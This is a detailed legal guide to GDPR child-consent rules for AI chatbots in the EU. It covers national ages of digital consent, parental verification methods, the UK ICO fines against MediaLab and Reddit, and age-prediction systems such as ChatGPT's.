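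Age limits differ between the main chatbots. OpenAI's European terms allow users from age 13, or from the minimum age in their country, but require a parent's permission for anyone under 18. Google lets teenagers use Gemini independently once they are old enough to manage their own Google account, an age that in Europe largely follows the national age of digital consent. Claude and Replika are restricted to users aged 18 or over. Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, closed its open-ended chats to minors in November 2025.

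### A service that says "18+" but has younger users

Under the EDPB guidelines, Article 8 does not apply to a service if the provider makes clear to potential users that it offers the service only to adults, and other evidence, such as the site's content or the provider's marketing plans, does not undermine this.

Two hypothetical apps both have terms that say "18+". One drafts legal letters, costs €30 a month and is advertised to law firms, though a few 16-year-olds use it for school essays. The other offers cartoon companions, including a "classmate", and its company pays teenage video creators to promote it. The legal app is not offered directly to a child, but the companion app very probably is, because its design and marketing contradict its terms. If the company relies on consent, it needs parental consent for every user below the national age of digital consent.

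Suppose instead that the companion app had sober marketing, but its analytics showed traffic rising sharply when schools close. Neither of the Board's two examples covers this case, but they are only examples. A company that knows it has thousands of 14-year-old users and changes nothing cannot credibly claim to offer its service only to adults. A regulator would probably want to know when the company found out about these users and what it did next.

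A service with a genuine 18+ rule falls outside Article 8, but the GDPR's other duties still apply. In a letter about social media, the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, said that Article 25 requires a service to take suitable measures to enforce whatever age limit it lawfully chooses. Article 25 requires providers to build data protection into a product's design, and it also applies to chatbots. Bird & Bird conclude from Irish decisions that a provider should also assess the risks to users who are younger than its terms allow.

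The provider's legal bases also fit poorly when minors use a service meant for adults. If the terms exclude a 15-year-old, the provider will struggle to argue that it needs her data to perform a contract with her. Her consent is doubtful too, because the notice she read was written for adults. The remaining basis is legitimate interests, which requires the provider to weigh the interests of a child it never planned for. A provider that sets an age limit of 18 without enforcing it effectively can therefore be worse off than one that openly accepts users from 13.

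### The age in each country

EU countries have used the whole range that Article 8 allows. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Age | EU countries |
|---|---|
| 13 | Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Malta, Portugal, Sweden |
| 14 | Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Italy, Lithuania, Spain |
| 15 | Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Greece, Slovenia |
| 16 | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia |

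Published lists of these ages go out of date quickly. *Digital Age of Consent under the GDPR*, a list by the compliance company GDPRLocal that includes the relevant national statutes, still gives 13 for Denmark and treats Slovenia's 15 as a proposal. Denmark raised its age to 15 in January 2024, partly to match its ages of criminal responsibility and sexual consent. Slovenia's age of 15 took effect with its new data protection act in January 2023. A provider should check the national statute before it builds an age into its sign-up page.

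More changes are pending. Spain has a bill to raise its digital age of consent from 14 to 16. Wilson Sonsini's *What's Next for Age Assurance Laws in Europe* (2026) reported in May that the bill was still a draft organic law and that the United Kingdom was consulting on its age of 13. Norway, where the GDPR also applies, has proposed moving from 13 to 15.

These ages are easy to confuse with the minimum ages for social media that many governments are now introducing. *European Countries Considering Social Media Delay's*, a May 2026 overview by the Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, lists Greece, which has passed a minimum of 15 from January 2027, and Germany, where the proposed minimum is 14. If the German proposal became law, a 14-year-old could open a social media account but would still need a parent's agreement for any processing based on consent until she turned 16.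 Dreyer (2026) explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the age of 15 in the proposed KIDS Act is likewise a minimum age for accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms.

The European Parliament's non-binding resolution *Protection of minors online* (2025) calls for a common minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent consents. This would simplify the rules on access to companion apps but leave the ages in Article 8 unchanged.

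### Which country's age applies

Suppose Fennel's Dublin company adds Sweden to its markets. A 14-year-old who lives in Stockholm wants to turn on the optional profile, and so do a friend from the same school year in Milan and a cousin of the same age in Munich.

If the minimum age in the child's country applies, the girls in Stockholm and Milan can consent alone, because the ages there are 13 and 14, but the cousin in Munich needs a parent's approval. If the minimum age in the provider's country applies, all three need a parent's approval, because Ireland's age is 16. If the founders had set up their company in Brussels, using the provider's country would let all three consent alone, and the cousin would lose the protection of Germany's higher age.

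Article 8 does not specify which country's age of consent applies when the provider and the child are in different countries. According to the EDPB's guidelines, this depends on whether each country's law refers to the provider's main establishment or to the child's residence, so a provider cannot always follow only its home country's law. Two countries can choose differently. Swedish law applies its age to children who live in Sweden, wherever the provider is. If Irish law applied the Irish age to Irish companies, a girl in Stockholm using an Irish company's service could be old enough to consent under one law and too young under the other.

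Norway plans to raise the age at which children can consent to data processing without a parent to 15. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission* (2025) includes the Norwegian justice ministry's reply to the Commission's questions about the plan. The ministry explained that Norway's current age does not apply to providers established in other EEA countries, so it does not cover a child in Oslo who uses a service run from Dublin. The ministry wants the new age to protect every child residing in Norway, wherever the provider is. It accepts that authorities and courts in the provider's country might apply their own lower age instead, and it knew of no case law on the question. The proposal excludes tourists because the ministry wanted a test that companies can manage, and residence changes less often than location.

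GDPRLocal recommends using the highest consent age among a provider's markets as the safer course. This is sensible for Fennel's profile, since asking for a parent's agreement until 16 satisfies every country's rule and affects one optional feature. But it means the girl in Milan cannot make a decision that Italian law allows her to make, and the company collects a parent's contact details that it may not need. A service that relied on consent for much more of its processing would have stronger reasons to apply the age set by each child's country of residence and record why.

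### Italy's rule for children under 14

Besides choosing an age threshold, Italy has set consent rules for children's use of AI in its national AI law, Law 132/2025, which has applied since 10 October 2025. Under Article 4(4), a person with parental responsibility must consent to a child under 14 accessing AI technologies and to the resulting processing of the child's data. Children aged 14 to 17 can consent for themselves to AI-related data processing if the information they receive is easy to find and understand.

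Italy's age of digital consent was already 14, but the new law applies that age more broadly. Article 8 of the GDPR concerns data processing based on consent, whereas the Italian law also covers access to AI itself and makes no explicit exception for providers that rely on contract. It is also not limited to services offered directly to children, so read literally, it could cover a translation app or the computer opponent in a chess game.

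This wording may conflict with the GDPR. Countries can choose the age in Article 8, but they have no general power to remove the other legal bases. In *ASNEF* (C-468/10), decided in 2011 under the EU's earlier data protection directive, the CJEU ruled that countries may not add conditions to those bases. Article 6(2) of the GDPR permits more specific national rules only for legal obligations and public tasks. If the Italian law meant that a provider could process a 13-year-old's prompts only on the basis of consent, it could be challenged.

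A narrower reading of Article 4(4) avoids most of the conflict. The provision requires compliance with the GDPR, so one can treat the parent's agreement as permission for the child to use the service, while the GDPR determines the legal basis for each purpose. Fennel would then need a parent's permission before a 13-year-old in Milan opened an account, but could still rely on a contract as the legal basis for processing her data to answer her questions.

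It is also unclear whether Italy can enforce that permission requirement against a company in Dublin. Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive, the country where an online service is established generally regulates it. In *Google Ireland* (C-376/22), decided in 2023, the CJEU held that another country cannot impose general and abstract obligations on a whole category of such services. The directive does not cover data protection, so this objection applies more to the access rule than to the rule on data. Article 4 also sets no fine of its own. A small company would still be unwise to rely on these arguments to launch in Italy when it could ask for a parent's permission or admit Italian users only if they are 14 or older.

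OpenAI's terms already require a parent's permission for every minor, which on paper goes beyond the Italian law.

### What a teenager has to understand

Even when a teenager is old enough to consent, the consent is valid only if it is informed and freely given, and the provider must be able to prove both. The provider must also make reasonable efforts to check that the teenager has reached the required age. The GDPR does not state this duty expressly, but the EDPB infers it because processing based on consent from a child who is too young is unlawful.

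EU transparency guidelines quoted by Bird & Bird require information addressed to children to use vocabulary, tone and style that a child recognises as meant for her. Providers can use comics, pictograms and animations, and the EDPB recommends visual elements. If a parent has to consent instead, the provider may need a second version, because an adult can make use of more detail about retention periods or suppliers.

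A privacy notice for adults might describe Fennel's profile as "processing of interaction data to derive learner attributes for personalisation purposes". Most 14-year-olds would stop reading there, so the company could instead write: "Fennel can keep a list of topics you find hard, such as fractions, and use it to choose exercises for you. It makes the list from your chats. You don't have to say yes, and Fennel will answer your questions either way. You can turn this off in Settings whenever you like, and we will then delete the list."

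Those four sentences cover what she needs to know to decide, including the unexpected fact that the list comes from her chats. A full notice must still name the company and explain her other rights, but that information can be one tap away. The company could show the text to a few pupils and ask them what Fennel will do if they agree. If they answer that it saves their homework, the text isn't clear enough, even if it is short.

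Refusing or withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB gives the example of a ticket agent that collects consent with a click but makes customers telephone during office hours to withdraw it, which breaches Article 7(3). Fennel can use one switch for both giving and withdrawing consent. Turning it off must not make the answers slower or worse in other respects. Processing before she withdrew consent remains lawful, but the company must then stop, and it must delete the profile unless another purpose justifies keeping it.

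Chatbots can pressure children in a way that web forms can't, because they can ask for consent in the voice of a character. When a companion chatbot tells a lonely 14-year-old that it would love to remember her and hopes she'll say yes, refusing feels like hurting a friend. It feels the same when the request appears halfway through a conversation about being bullied. A plain settings screen, written in the company's name and shown at a neutral moment, gives her a fairer choice and gives the company better evidence that she chose freely.

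To prove consent, the company can keep a record of the session, the steps the pupil completed and the text she saw. It should not collect her passport for this. Consent has no fixed expiry date under the GDPR, but a considerable change in the processing requires new consent. If Fennel began to infer a pupil's mood as well as her weak topics, her consent to a list about fractions would not cover the change. The EDPB also recommends renewing consent at intervals. A reminder at the start of each school year would suit a user who first agreed at 13 and is now 16.

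### Help that a child can seek alone

A child may need advice about the people who would otherwise have to consent, so Recital 38 of the GDPR provides that parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. The EDPB gives the example of an online chat service for child protection. A 12-year-old can tell such a service about violence at home without the service first asking her father for consent.

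A children's helpline that used an AI system to answer messages at night would have a good claim to this exemption because it provides counselling directly to children. A general chatbot has a weaker claim, even when a girl asks it how to tell her mother that she has stopped eating, because the exemption depends on the type of service rather than the content of a conversation. A companion app should not qualify just because its advertising calls it "supportive". Otherwise, the companies with the most incentive to keep children talking could avoid the need for parental consent by changing their advertising.

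The exemption removes only the need for a parent's consent. The helpline still needs a legal basis, a notice that a frightened child can follow, and an additional ground for handling health data. It must also either consider whether a very young child can understand what she is agreeing to or rely on a basis other than consent.

Italy's AI law contains no matching exception. Taken literally, it would require a 13-year-old in Milan to get a parent's consent before writing to the helpline's AI system, but not before writing to a human counsellor there. Because Article 4(4) requires compliance with the GDPR, an Italian court could rely on Recital 38 to apply the exception anyway. But a recital creates no right by itself, so a helpline that wants to avoid the risk can have a person answer Italian children under 14.

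## Obtaining and checking a parent's consent

A 14-year-old in Munich wants to turn on Fennel's profile of her weak spots. Germany's age of digital consent is 16, so a parent has to agree. Article 8(2) requires the company to make "reasonable efforts" to verify that whoever agreed holds parental responsibility for her, "taking into consideration available technology". The GDPR does not specify a method or define how much effort is reasonable.

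Under Article 8, a parent can either give consent or authorise the child's. Authorising suits teenagers better, because the teenager reads the explanation and chooses, and the parent approves the choice. In France, Article 45 of the data protection act makes consent for a child under 15 valid only if the child and the holder or holders of parental responsibility give it jointly. A French parent therefore can't consent on behalf of a 14-year-old who doesn't want the feature.

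### What the company has to establish

The company needs to know three things:

- The child is below the age of digital consent.
- The person agreeing is an adult.
- That adult holds parental responsibility for this particular child.

Evidence of a person's age, parenthood or custody rarely proves either of the others. A passport can show that a woman is 41, but not that she has a daughter or that a court has left her with custody.

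A service needs to check a child's age first, because a child who claims to be 16 never sees the request for a parent's consent. A company should check such a claim, but under the EDPB's consent guidelines it can accept a child's statement that they are too young without further checks. Many services check ages poorly and don't tell children to ask a parent. In November 2025, 27 data protection authorities examined nearly 900 websites and apps that children use and got past the age checks on 72% of them, according to Biometric Update's *‘Privacy Sweep’ finds EU online safety measures stagnating over past decade*. Only 35% of the services with high-risk features showed a notice urging children to ask a parent's permission.

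A company can make reasonable efforts to verify a parent's consent and still be deceived. Those efforts satisfy Article 8(2), but under Article 8(1) the processing is lawful only if a holder of parental responsibility actually gave or authorised the consent. If the girl in Munich forges her mother's approval, Fennel's company may have met its duty to verify and still have no valid consent. It would have to stop the processing once it discovered the forgery, but a regulator would have little reason to fine it for the weeks before, provided the check suited the risk.

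The company also has to process some data before a parent agrees, including the girl's age and her mother's email address. It can't base this processing on the consent it is still seeking. Legitimate interests would be the natural basis, as long as the company uses the address only for the request and deletes it if nobody answers.

### Five methods, from weakest to strongest

| Method | What it proves | Data it collects | How a child gets round it |
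|---|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | Someone with access to the address clicked a link | The parent's email address | She creates a second address |
| Linked family account | The holder of another account, registered as an adult's, accepted the link | The connection between the two accounts | She uses a sibling's account or registers one with a false birth date |
| Card or bank payment | The payer can use a card or bank account, usually an adult's | The account holder's name and payment details | She borrows a card or uses one issued to teenagers |
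| Identity document | The holder's name and age and, with a live face match, that the holder is present | An image of the document, often also of the face | She photographs a parent's document or asks an adult friend |
| Digital credential of parental responsibility | The adult is legally responsible for this child | Potentially only a yes or no | She uses a parent's unlocked phone |

From email to identity documents, the methods get steadily better at proving that an adult is involved, but hardly any better at proving that the adult is the child's parent. A neighbour or a 19-year-old brother can pass a document check as easily as a mother can. Matching surnames would not help much, since many children have a different surname from one of their parents. A birth certificate would prove parentage at birth but not what a family court decided later, and requiring one would be grossly disproportionate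 for storing a list about fractions.

The strength of a linked family account as evidence depends on how the company that runs it checked the parent. If the company checked her card when she opened the account, the chatbot provider benefits from that check. If it only asked for her date of birth, the link is little better evidence than an email. The provider should find out which check the company made before relying on the account.

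For bank payments, the EDPB suggests a one-cent transfer with a line in which the account holder confirms having parental responsibility. This is still only a declaration, but the transfer records the name of an adult who makes it falsely. The EDPB also wants an alternative for parents without a bank account. A trusted third party can check the card or document and report only the result, so that the provider holds less data.

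A digital credential would solve most of the problems with checking a parent's consent, but it does not yet exist. EU countries are due to offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which can prove that someone is an adult but not that they have custody of a child. The proposed KIDS Act would require proof of custody from parents who set up a restricted social media account for a 13- or 14-year-old. According to *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen*, such proofs are not currently available, and the European Data Protection Supervisor wants the requirement to apply only once they are available across the EU. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* that Germany is among the governments with doubts about the plan. In 2018, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership called for a recognised method of verifying parents that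 would work worldwide.

Because Article 8(2) refers to available technology, no regulator can fault Fennel's company today for not using a custody credential, but that will change if one becomes common. The EDPB expects companies to constantly review their methods and the technology, so a check that is reasonable in 2026 may be too weak a few years later.

### Matching the check to the risk

The EDPB says that the check of a parent's consent should be stronger when the processing is riskier. Email may be enough when the risk is low, while high-risk processing may require more proof. Whatever the risk, the company should avoid collecting too much data for the check.

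Suppose a company wants its AI language tutor to keep a list of the Italian words a pupil gets wrong. The list reveals little about her, nobody else sees it, and she can delete it. The company can follow the EDPB's example of a gaming platform. It asks the pupil whether she is below the national age of digital consent. If she is, it explains that a parent has to agree and asks for the parent's email address. It then emails the parent, describes the list, obtains consent and takes reasonable steps to confirm that the adult has parental responsibility. If someone complains, it checks the pupil's age more closely.

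A determined 13-year-old can get around this check in five minutes by creating a new email address. That is tolerable when the data is a list of misspelt words, because a stricter check would mean collecting a parent's passport to protect the child from a very small risk.

Email confirmation is not enough when a companion chatbot would store everything a 14-year-old has told it about her friends, her body and her moods. The record could hurt her badly if it leaked, and the company could use it to keep her talking. The company could ask an outside verifier to confirm that the approving person is an adult, obtain a signed declaration of parental responsibility, and contact the parent again after a few weeks, when it would probably find out if the child had used a borrowed card or phone.

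Even then, the company is relying on a declaration to establish the parental relationship. If it concludes in its DPIA that a false approval would expose the child to serious harm, it should leave the memory feature out for children of that age rather than try to improve the paperwork.

### Why parental controls are not consent

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent or a teenager sends an invitation, and once the other accepts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory or the use of chats for training. The parent cannot read the conversations. In 2025, Google began opening Gemini to children under 13 whose parents managed their accounts through Family Link, its supervision app. It emailed parents to say that access was coming and that they could turn it off.

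Suppose the mother in Munich links her account to her daughter's because she wants the chatbot off after nine in the evening. She has agreed to a time limit, but she may not know that the service can build a profile of her daughter, so her acceptance of the link is neither specific nor informed consent to that profile. The link also doesn't show that she is the girl's mother.

Consent under the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, so a parent who does not turn off a feature that is on by default has not consented. A provider that relies on consent therefore could not obtain it by sending the kind of email Google sent, even if every parent read it.

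A linked account can still be a good way to ask for the mother's consent. The provider could show her a separate screen that describes the profile, keep the profile off until she approves it, and record what she saw and when. The provider would also need to know how reliably the account shows that she is an adult, and ask her to confirm that she has parental responsibility.

Article 8 covers little of what ChatGPT does, so OpenAI rarely needs the link to count as consent. The controls can still support its other legal bases. A parent's approval may strengthen a minor's contract, and an option to turn off training is a safeguard that counts in the balancing test.

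### Two British fines

In February 2026 the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined MediaLab, the American company that owned the image-sharing site Imgur. MediaLab had treated parental supervision as a substitute for consent. Imgur's terms let children under 13 use the site under a parent's supervision and referred parents to commercial filtering software.

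The ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026) shows that MediaLab did little to enforce those terms. The company did not ask for dates of birth and could not tell whether a parent was supervising an account. Asked how many underage accounts it had removed in the past 12 months, it answered "None". It told the ICO that it relied on consent, but when asked how it obtained parents' consent, it pointed to the pop-up that asked users to accept personalised advertising when they registered.

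The ICO estimated that between 46,000 and 96,000 children under 13 used Imgur each year from 2021 to 2023. Since MediaLab had never sought a parent's consent, the ICO found that it had no legal basis for processing their data. The finding did not cover processing needed to identify and remove these children. The ICO first proposed a fine of £393,000 but reduced it to £247,590, of which £165,375 was for the missing legal basis and £82,215 for the lack of a DPIA. MediaLab accepted the main finding in principle and had already blocked UK users.

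Later that month, the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million. Reddit's terms banned children under 13, but it had no measures to check users' ages until July 2025, according to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026). Although Reddit allowed users aged 13 and over, it also had not carried out a DPIA on the risks to children before January 2025.

Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO's Reddit decision and Ofcom's comparable powers* explains why the three legal bases Reddit tried all failed. Reddit had asked users to accept advertising and analytics cookies, but it had not ensured that a parent gave or authorised consent for children under 13. It could not rely on contract because it did not offer the platform to those children, so they had no offer to accept. Legitimate interests failed the balancing test.

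Reed Smith's *UK ramps up underage user restrictions and enforcement* adds that, in the ICO's view, Reddit had no legitimate interest in processing the data of people its terms excluded. Reddit had argued that under-13s made up only about 1% of its users, but the ICO considered the absolute number of children, which was substantial.

The ICO reduced the fine from £17.6 million after considering Reddit's arguments and revising parts of its assessment, according to MLex's *Reddit's £14.5m UK privacy fine was cut by almost a fifth* (2026). Reddit appealed in April and withdrew the appeal in December. *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company still disagrees with the decision. Because Reddit withdrew its appeal, the fine is final and no tribunal has tested the ICO's reasoning.

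Neither decision binds an authority in the EU, but the central argument also applies there because Article 8 has almost the same wording in both versions of the GDPR, apart from the UK's fixed age of 13. A company that relies on consent and has no valid parental consent has no legal basis. It therefore risks the GDPR's higher maximum fine, not only the lower one for breaching Article 8. In Germany, the same facts would also involve users aged 13 to 15.

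Any AI company that excludes children in its terms but does not enforce the rule should worry about the ICO's reasoning on contract. EU authorities are less certain to adopt the ICO's reading of "offered directly to a child". The ICO applies those words to any service open to under-18s, whereas EU authorities could give more weight to context. The ICO also applies the UK's statutory Children's Code, which EU authorities do not.

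Neither MediaLab nor Reddit had tried to verify a parent, so the fines leave open whether an email would have been enough.

### Separated parents and children in care

The GDPR refers to "the holder of parental responsibility" and leaves national family law to determine who that is and whether one parent can act alone. In Germany, separated parents who share custody must agree on matters of considerable importance, while the parent the child lives with decides everyday matters. The Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf held in 2021 that publishing a child's photos on Facebook required both parents' agreement. Storing a child's list of Italian vocabulary looks like an everyday matter, but letting a companion chatbot permanently store what a child confides may be one of considerable importance.

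A chatbot provider cannot study custody orders for every user. For a low-risk feature, it can reasonably accept one parent's approval and switch the feature off if the other parent shows parental responsibility and objects, because the child loses only something optional. The provider should not give either parent the other's contact details, since one of them may have moved away to escape violence.

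The person who looks after a child in care from day to day may have no legal power to consent for her. The EDPB notes that several people can hold parental responsibility, and that the holder can be an organisation. In practice this may be a youth welfare office, which has no passport to scan and is unlikely to make a one-cent bank transfer as verification. A form that asks for "Mum or Dad" doesn't work for this child. The company should ask who can legally make decisions for her, accept an official address, and have a person handle unusual cases. If nobody answers for weeks, she should still be able to use everything that does not depend on consent.

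### When asking a parent does harm

A parent who receives a consent request learns something about how the child uses the service. If a 15-year-old in Munich has been asking a chatbot whether he might be gay, an email inviting his father to approve "memory for your son's conversations about relationships" could put the boy in danger. The exemption from parental consent for counselling services probably won't cover a general chatbot.

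The company can reduce this risk by describing the feature in general terms and showing the teenager the message before it is sent. The message should never include anything he has typed. He must also be able to cancel the request and keep using the service without the feature. Otherwise he is likely to lie about his age, and the company will then treat him as an adult.

Consenting to processing doesn't entitle a parent to read the child's chats. The right of access in Article 15 belongs to the child, and a parent who uses it acts on the child's behalf. A provider that receives such a request about a teenager should consider whether disclosure serves the teenager's interests and check the national law on representing minors. A safety alert can save a child whose parents don't know she plans to harm herself, but it can make things worse if a parent is the reason she plans to. The provider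 should tell teenagers in advance what triggers an alert and who receives it, and always offer a source of help outside the family.

### Withdrawal and the child's birthday

Parents must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. A parent who consented through an emailed link may not have a Fennel account, so the confirmation message should contain a withdrawal link that still works two years later.

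The daughter should also be able to turn the profile off. Under Article 7(3), the right to withdraw consent belongs to the data subject, who is the child, and forcing a 14-year-old to keep a profile she no longer wants would protect nobody. Both she and her parent would thus have to agree to turn the feature on, but either could turn it off.

According to the EDPB, a parent's consent remains valid if the child does nothing after reaching the age of digital consent, but from that age the child can confirm, change or withdraw it, and the company must tell the child so.

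To send that message on time, Fennel's company needs to keep the date she reaches the relevant age, but not a copy of the document that proved it. The message should go to her, not only to her parent's address. It could tell her that her mother allowed Fennel to keep a list of topics she finds hard, show her the list, and let her keep or delete it with one tap.

A child has a right under Article 17(1)(f) to have her personal data erased if a company collected it in connection with an online service offered directly to a child. Under Recital 65, she can still use that right as an adult.

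## Finding out how old users are

Fennel's company can ask a parent for consent only if it knows that the pupil is a child. Even without a general duty to check users' ages, it needs some idea of them to apply Article 8 and to comply with Articles 24 and 25, which require measures that match the risks of the processing. A chatbot that remembers intimate conversations poses different risks to a 13-year-old and a 40-year-old, so the right measures depend on the user's age.

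A company needs less information about age if it gives everyone the protection a child should have. For minors, Fennel does not personalise ads and leaves the profile off by default. If it treated adults the same way, mistaking a 15-year-old for an adult would do little harm. Fennel would still need to know her age before she switched on the profile.

The company should also decide which age thresholds it needs to check. Fennel's terms set a minimum age of 13, the ages of digital consent range from 13 to 16, and some chatbot features suit only adults. A method that separates most adults from most children may be useless for telling whether a girl in Munich is 15 or 16.

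### How each method works

In self-declaration, users enter their date of birth at sign-up, and the software calculates their age and admits, restricts or refuses them. The sign-up page should not suggest an adult birth year or state the minimum age for access. After a refusal, a child can go back and enter an earlier birth year, so the Garante ordered Replika to add a cooling-off period.

Age estimation from a face starts with a live picture. The software checks that the camera is filming a person and not a photo of someone older, then locates the face. A model trained on faces of known age estimates the person's age from the image, for example as 19.4 years. The service compares this estimate with a threshold and should then delete the picture. The method does not need to identify the person, though the GDPR's rules on biometric data may still apply.

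A provider can predict users' ages from their behaviour or conversations, without a camera. It trains a model on accounts whose holders' ages it knows or believes it knows. The model then uses signals such as topics and hours of use to score how likely other users are to be minors, and the provider restricts accounts that score above a cut-off. A new account offers few signals, so a 12-year-old may have many conversations before her score rises. A maths teacher who pastes in homework every afternoon may be mistaken for a 14-year-old.

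In a document check, the user photographs a passport or identity card. The software checks for signs of forgery, reads the date of birth and often compares the portrait with a live selfie, to catch a child using someone else's card. The document gives an exact age, but it also exposes the user's name, face and perhaps address. Many 13-year-olds also have no identity document of their own.

A digital credential can prove that a user is over 18 without revealing anything else, such as their name or birth date. A trusted organisation, such as a bank or a public authority, checks the user's age once and puts a signed credential on their phone. When a chatbot's provider requests proof, the phone sends the answer "over 18", and the provider verifies the signature.

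If a user presented the same age token everywhere, companies could use it to recognise her across services. The EDPB's *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025) describes two remedies. The issuer can supply a batch of single-use tokens, or the phone can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Neither remedy helps if a father hands his unlocked phone to his son. Lacking a token also doesn't prove that someone is a child, since many adults won't have one.

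### How accurate face estimation is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) independently tests commercial software that estimates age from faces. In its 2024 evaluation of six products, the best had an average error of 3.1 years on visa photos, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. NIST has since tested newer versions, so some products may now be more accurate.

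Results for teenagers matter more here than an average over all ages. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in June 2025 that face scans in a government-backed trial estimated school students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases. Those estimates are much more accurate than one would expect from NIST's average, but still too imprecise to reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

A rough calculation, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve around the true age, suggests that someone aged 17 and a half would pass an "over 18" check about 45% of the time when the average error is 3.1 years. With the smaller errors of the Australian trial, the figure is still about 32%. More accurate software therefore helps less than one might expect for people this close to 18.

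Services therefore often add a buffer and accept a facial age estimate on its own only if it is, say, 25 or higher. With the average error NIST measured, this would cut the share of 17-and-a-half-year-olds who pass to about 3%. But nearly four in five 22-year-olds would also fail and have to prove their age some other way, usually with a document.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI first predicts a user's age from behaviour, then uses a face or document check if the user appeals. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists among the signals the general topics a user talks about, the times of day she uses the service, how she uses her account and how long it has existed. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the January launch announcement, adds the age she stated. A prediction can override that stated age, and it can change later, so an account may move from the adult version to the teen version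 after months of use.

Since August 2026 the teen version of ChatGPT has been a separate product. OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026). The teen version restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play, among other things, and carries no ads. When OpenAI lacks information or confidence about someone's age, it applies the more protective settings. It also applies them to people who use ChatGPT without logging in, according to *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (OpenAI, 2026).

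An adult whom the system has placed in the teen version can appeal through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI stops predicting the age of anyone Persona has verified. An adult who doesn't want to appeal can keep using the teen version of ChatGPT.

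The opposite mistake, treating a teenager as an adult, is harder to correct. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, when the system concludes that a teenager has become an adult, she and any parent with a linked account get about a week's notice. If she does nothing, the teen protections end, along with the parental link and its safety alerts. She can keep them by verifying that she is under 18, but her parent cannot do this for her. A 16-year-old who dislikes quiet hours has little reason to submit a selfie to restore them.

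The system also distinguishes only between users under and over 18. That helps OpenAI apply its teen settings, but if the system wrongly treats a German minor as an adult, it doesn't establish whether she has reached 16 and can consent to personalised ads. Nor does it identify children under 13, whom the terms exclude. A 12-year-old who claims to be 20 could be given the version for teenagers even though she should not have an account.

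OpenAI very probably uses age prediction in the EU now, but it does not list the countries covered. In January 2026 it promised age prediction there within weeks, and in May it was still promising it "soon". The worldwide rollout of ChatGPT for Teens began on 18 August, and *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company expected to finish within two weeks. OpenAI's current help page includes special instructions for Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document. *OpenAI will estimate ChatGPT users’ ages from their activity* (Kicevski, 2026) reported in February that Italian users had 60 days to verify their age. The option to verify varies by account.

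Alongside the GDPR, the Digital Services Act puts pressure on services in the EU to check users' ages. On 31 August the EU made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot subject to the Act's stricter duties. *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI had four months to comply, including by assessing and reducing risks to users' well-being. The Act mentions age verification as one possible way to reduce risk.

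### A million accounts

OpenAI published no error rates when it launched age prediction, so outsiders cannot calculate how many teenagers it misses. On a hypothetical service with 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of them belonging to minors, a system that detects 95% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults would miss 5,000 minors and wrongly flag 45,000 adults.

Of the 100,000 minors, the system finds 95,000 and misses 5,000. Of the 900,000 adults, it wrongly restricts 45,000. Nearly a third of the 140,000 accounts it flags therefore belong to adults, so a flag from a "95% accurate" system does not mean the user is 95% likely to be a minor. If only 2% of the accounts belonged to minors, the same system would flag 68,000 accounts, and 49,000 of them (72%) would belong to adults.

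The company can move the cut-off to misclassify fewer minors as adults, but it will then misclassify more adults as minors, and vice versa. The table assumes that the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| When the system restricts an account | Minors detected | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 83% | 1% | 17,000 | 9,000 |
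| At the original cut-off | 95% | 5% | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| On slight suspicion | 99% | 17% | 1,000 | 153,000 |

Moving from a cut-off that requires strong evidence to the original cut-off protects 12,000 more minors and restricts 36,000 more adults, or three adults for each minor. Lowering the cut-off further protects only 4,000 more minors and restricts another 108,000 adults, or 27 for each minor. Past a certain point, the company would gain more from finding a better signal than from lowering the cut-off again.

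The right cut-off depends on what happens to users flagged as minors. If adults flagged by mistake lose romantic role play and can get it back with a selfie, 45,000 mistakes may be tolerable. If they are locked out of the service until they upload a passport, the same error rate produces up to 45,000 passport scans that someone has to keep secure. The harm from missing a minor also varies, and is much greater for a 13-year-old in a sexual role play than for a 17-year-old who sees an ad for running shoes.

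### The EDPB's ten principles

The Board's statement of February 2025 covers all forms of age assurance, not only those for chatbots. Its ten principles are, in short:

1. Rights and freedoms: the child's best interests are a primary consideration, and they include access to information as well as protection.
2. Proportionality: the provider shows that the risks justify a check and uses the least intrusive method that works.
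3. Preventing data protection risks: the check gives nobody a new way to identify, locate, profile or track people.
4. Purpose limitation and data minimisation: the provider collects only the age attribute it needs, often just "over" or "under".
5. Effectiveness: people can actually use the method, it is accurate enough for its purpose, and it resists likely tricks.
6. Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the provider has a legal basis and explains beforehand who handles the data, for how long, and how to challenge a mistake.
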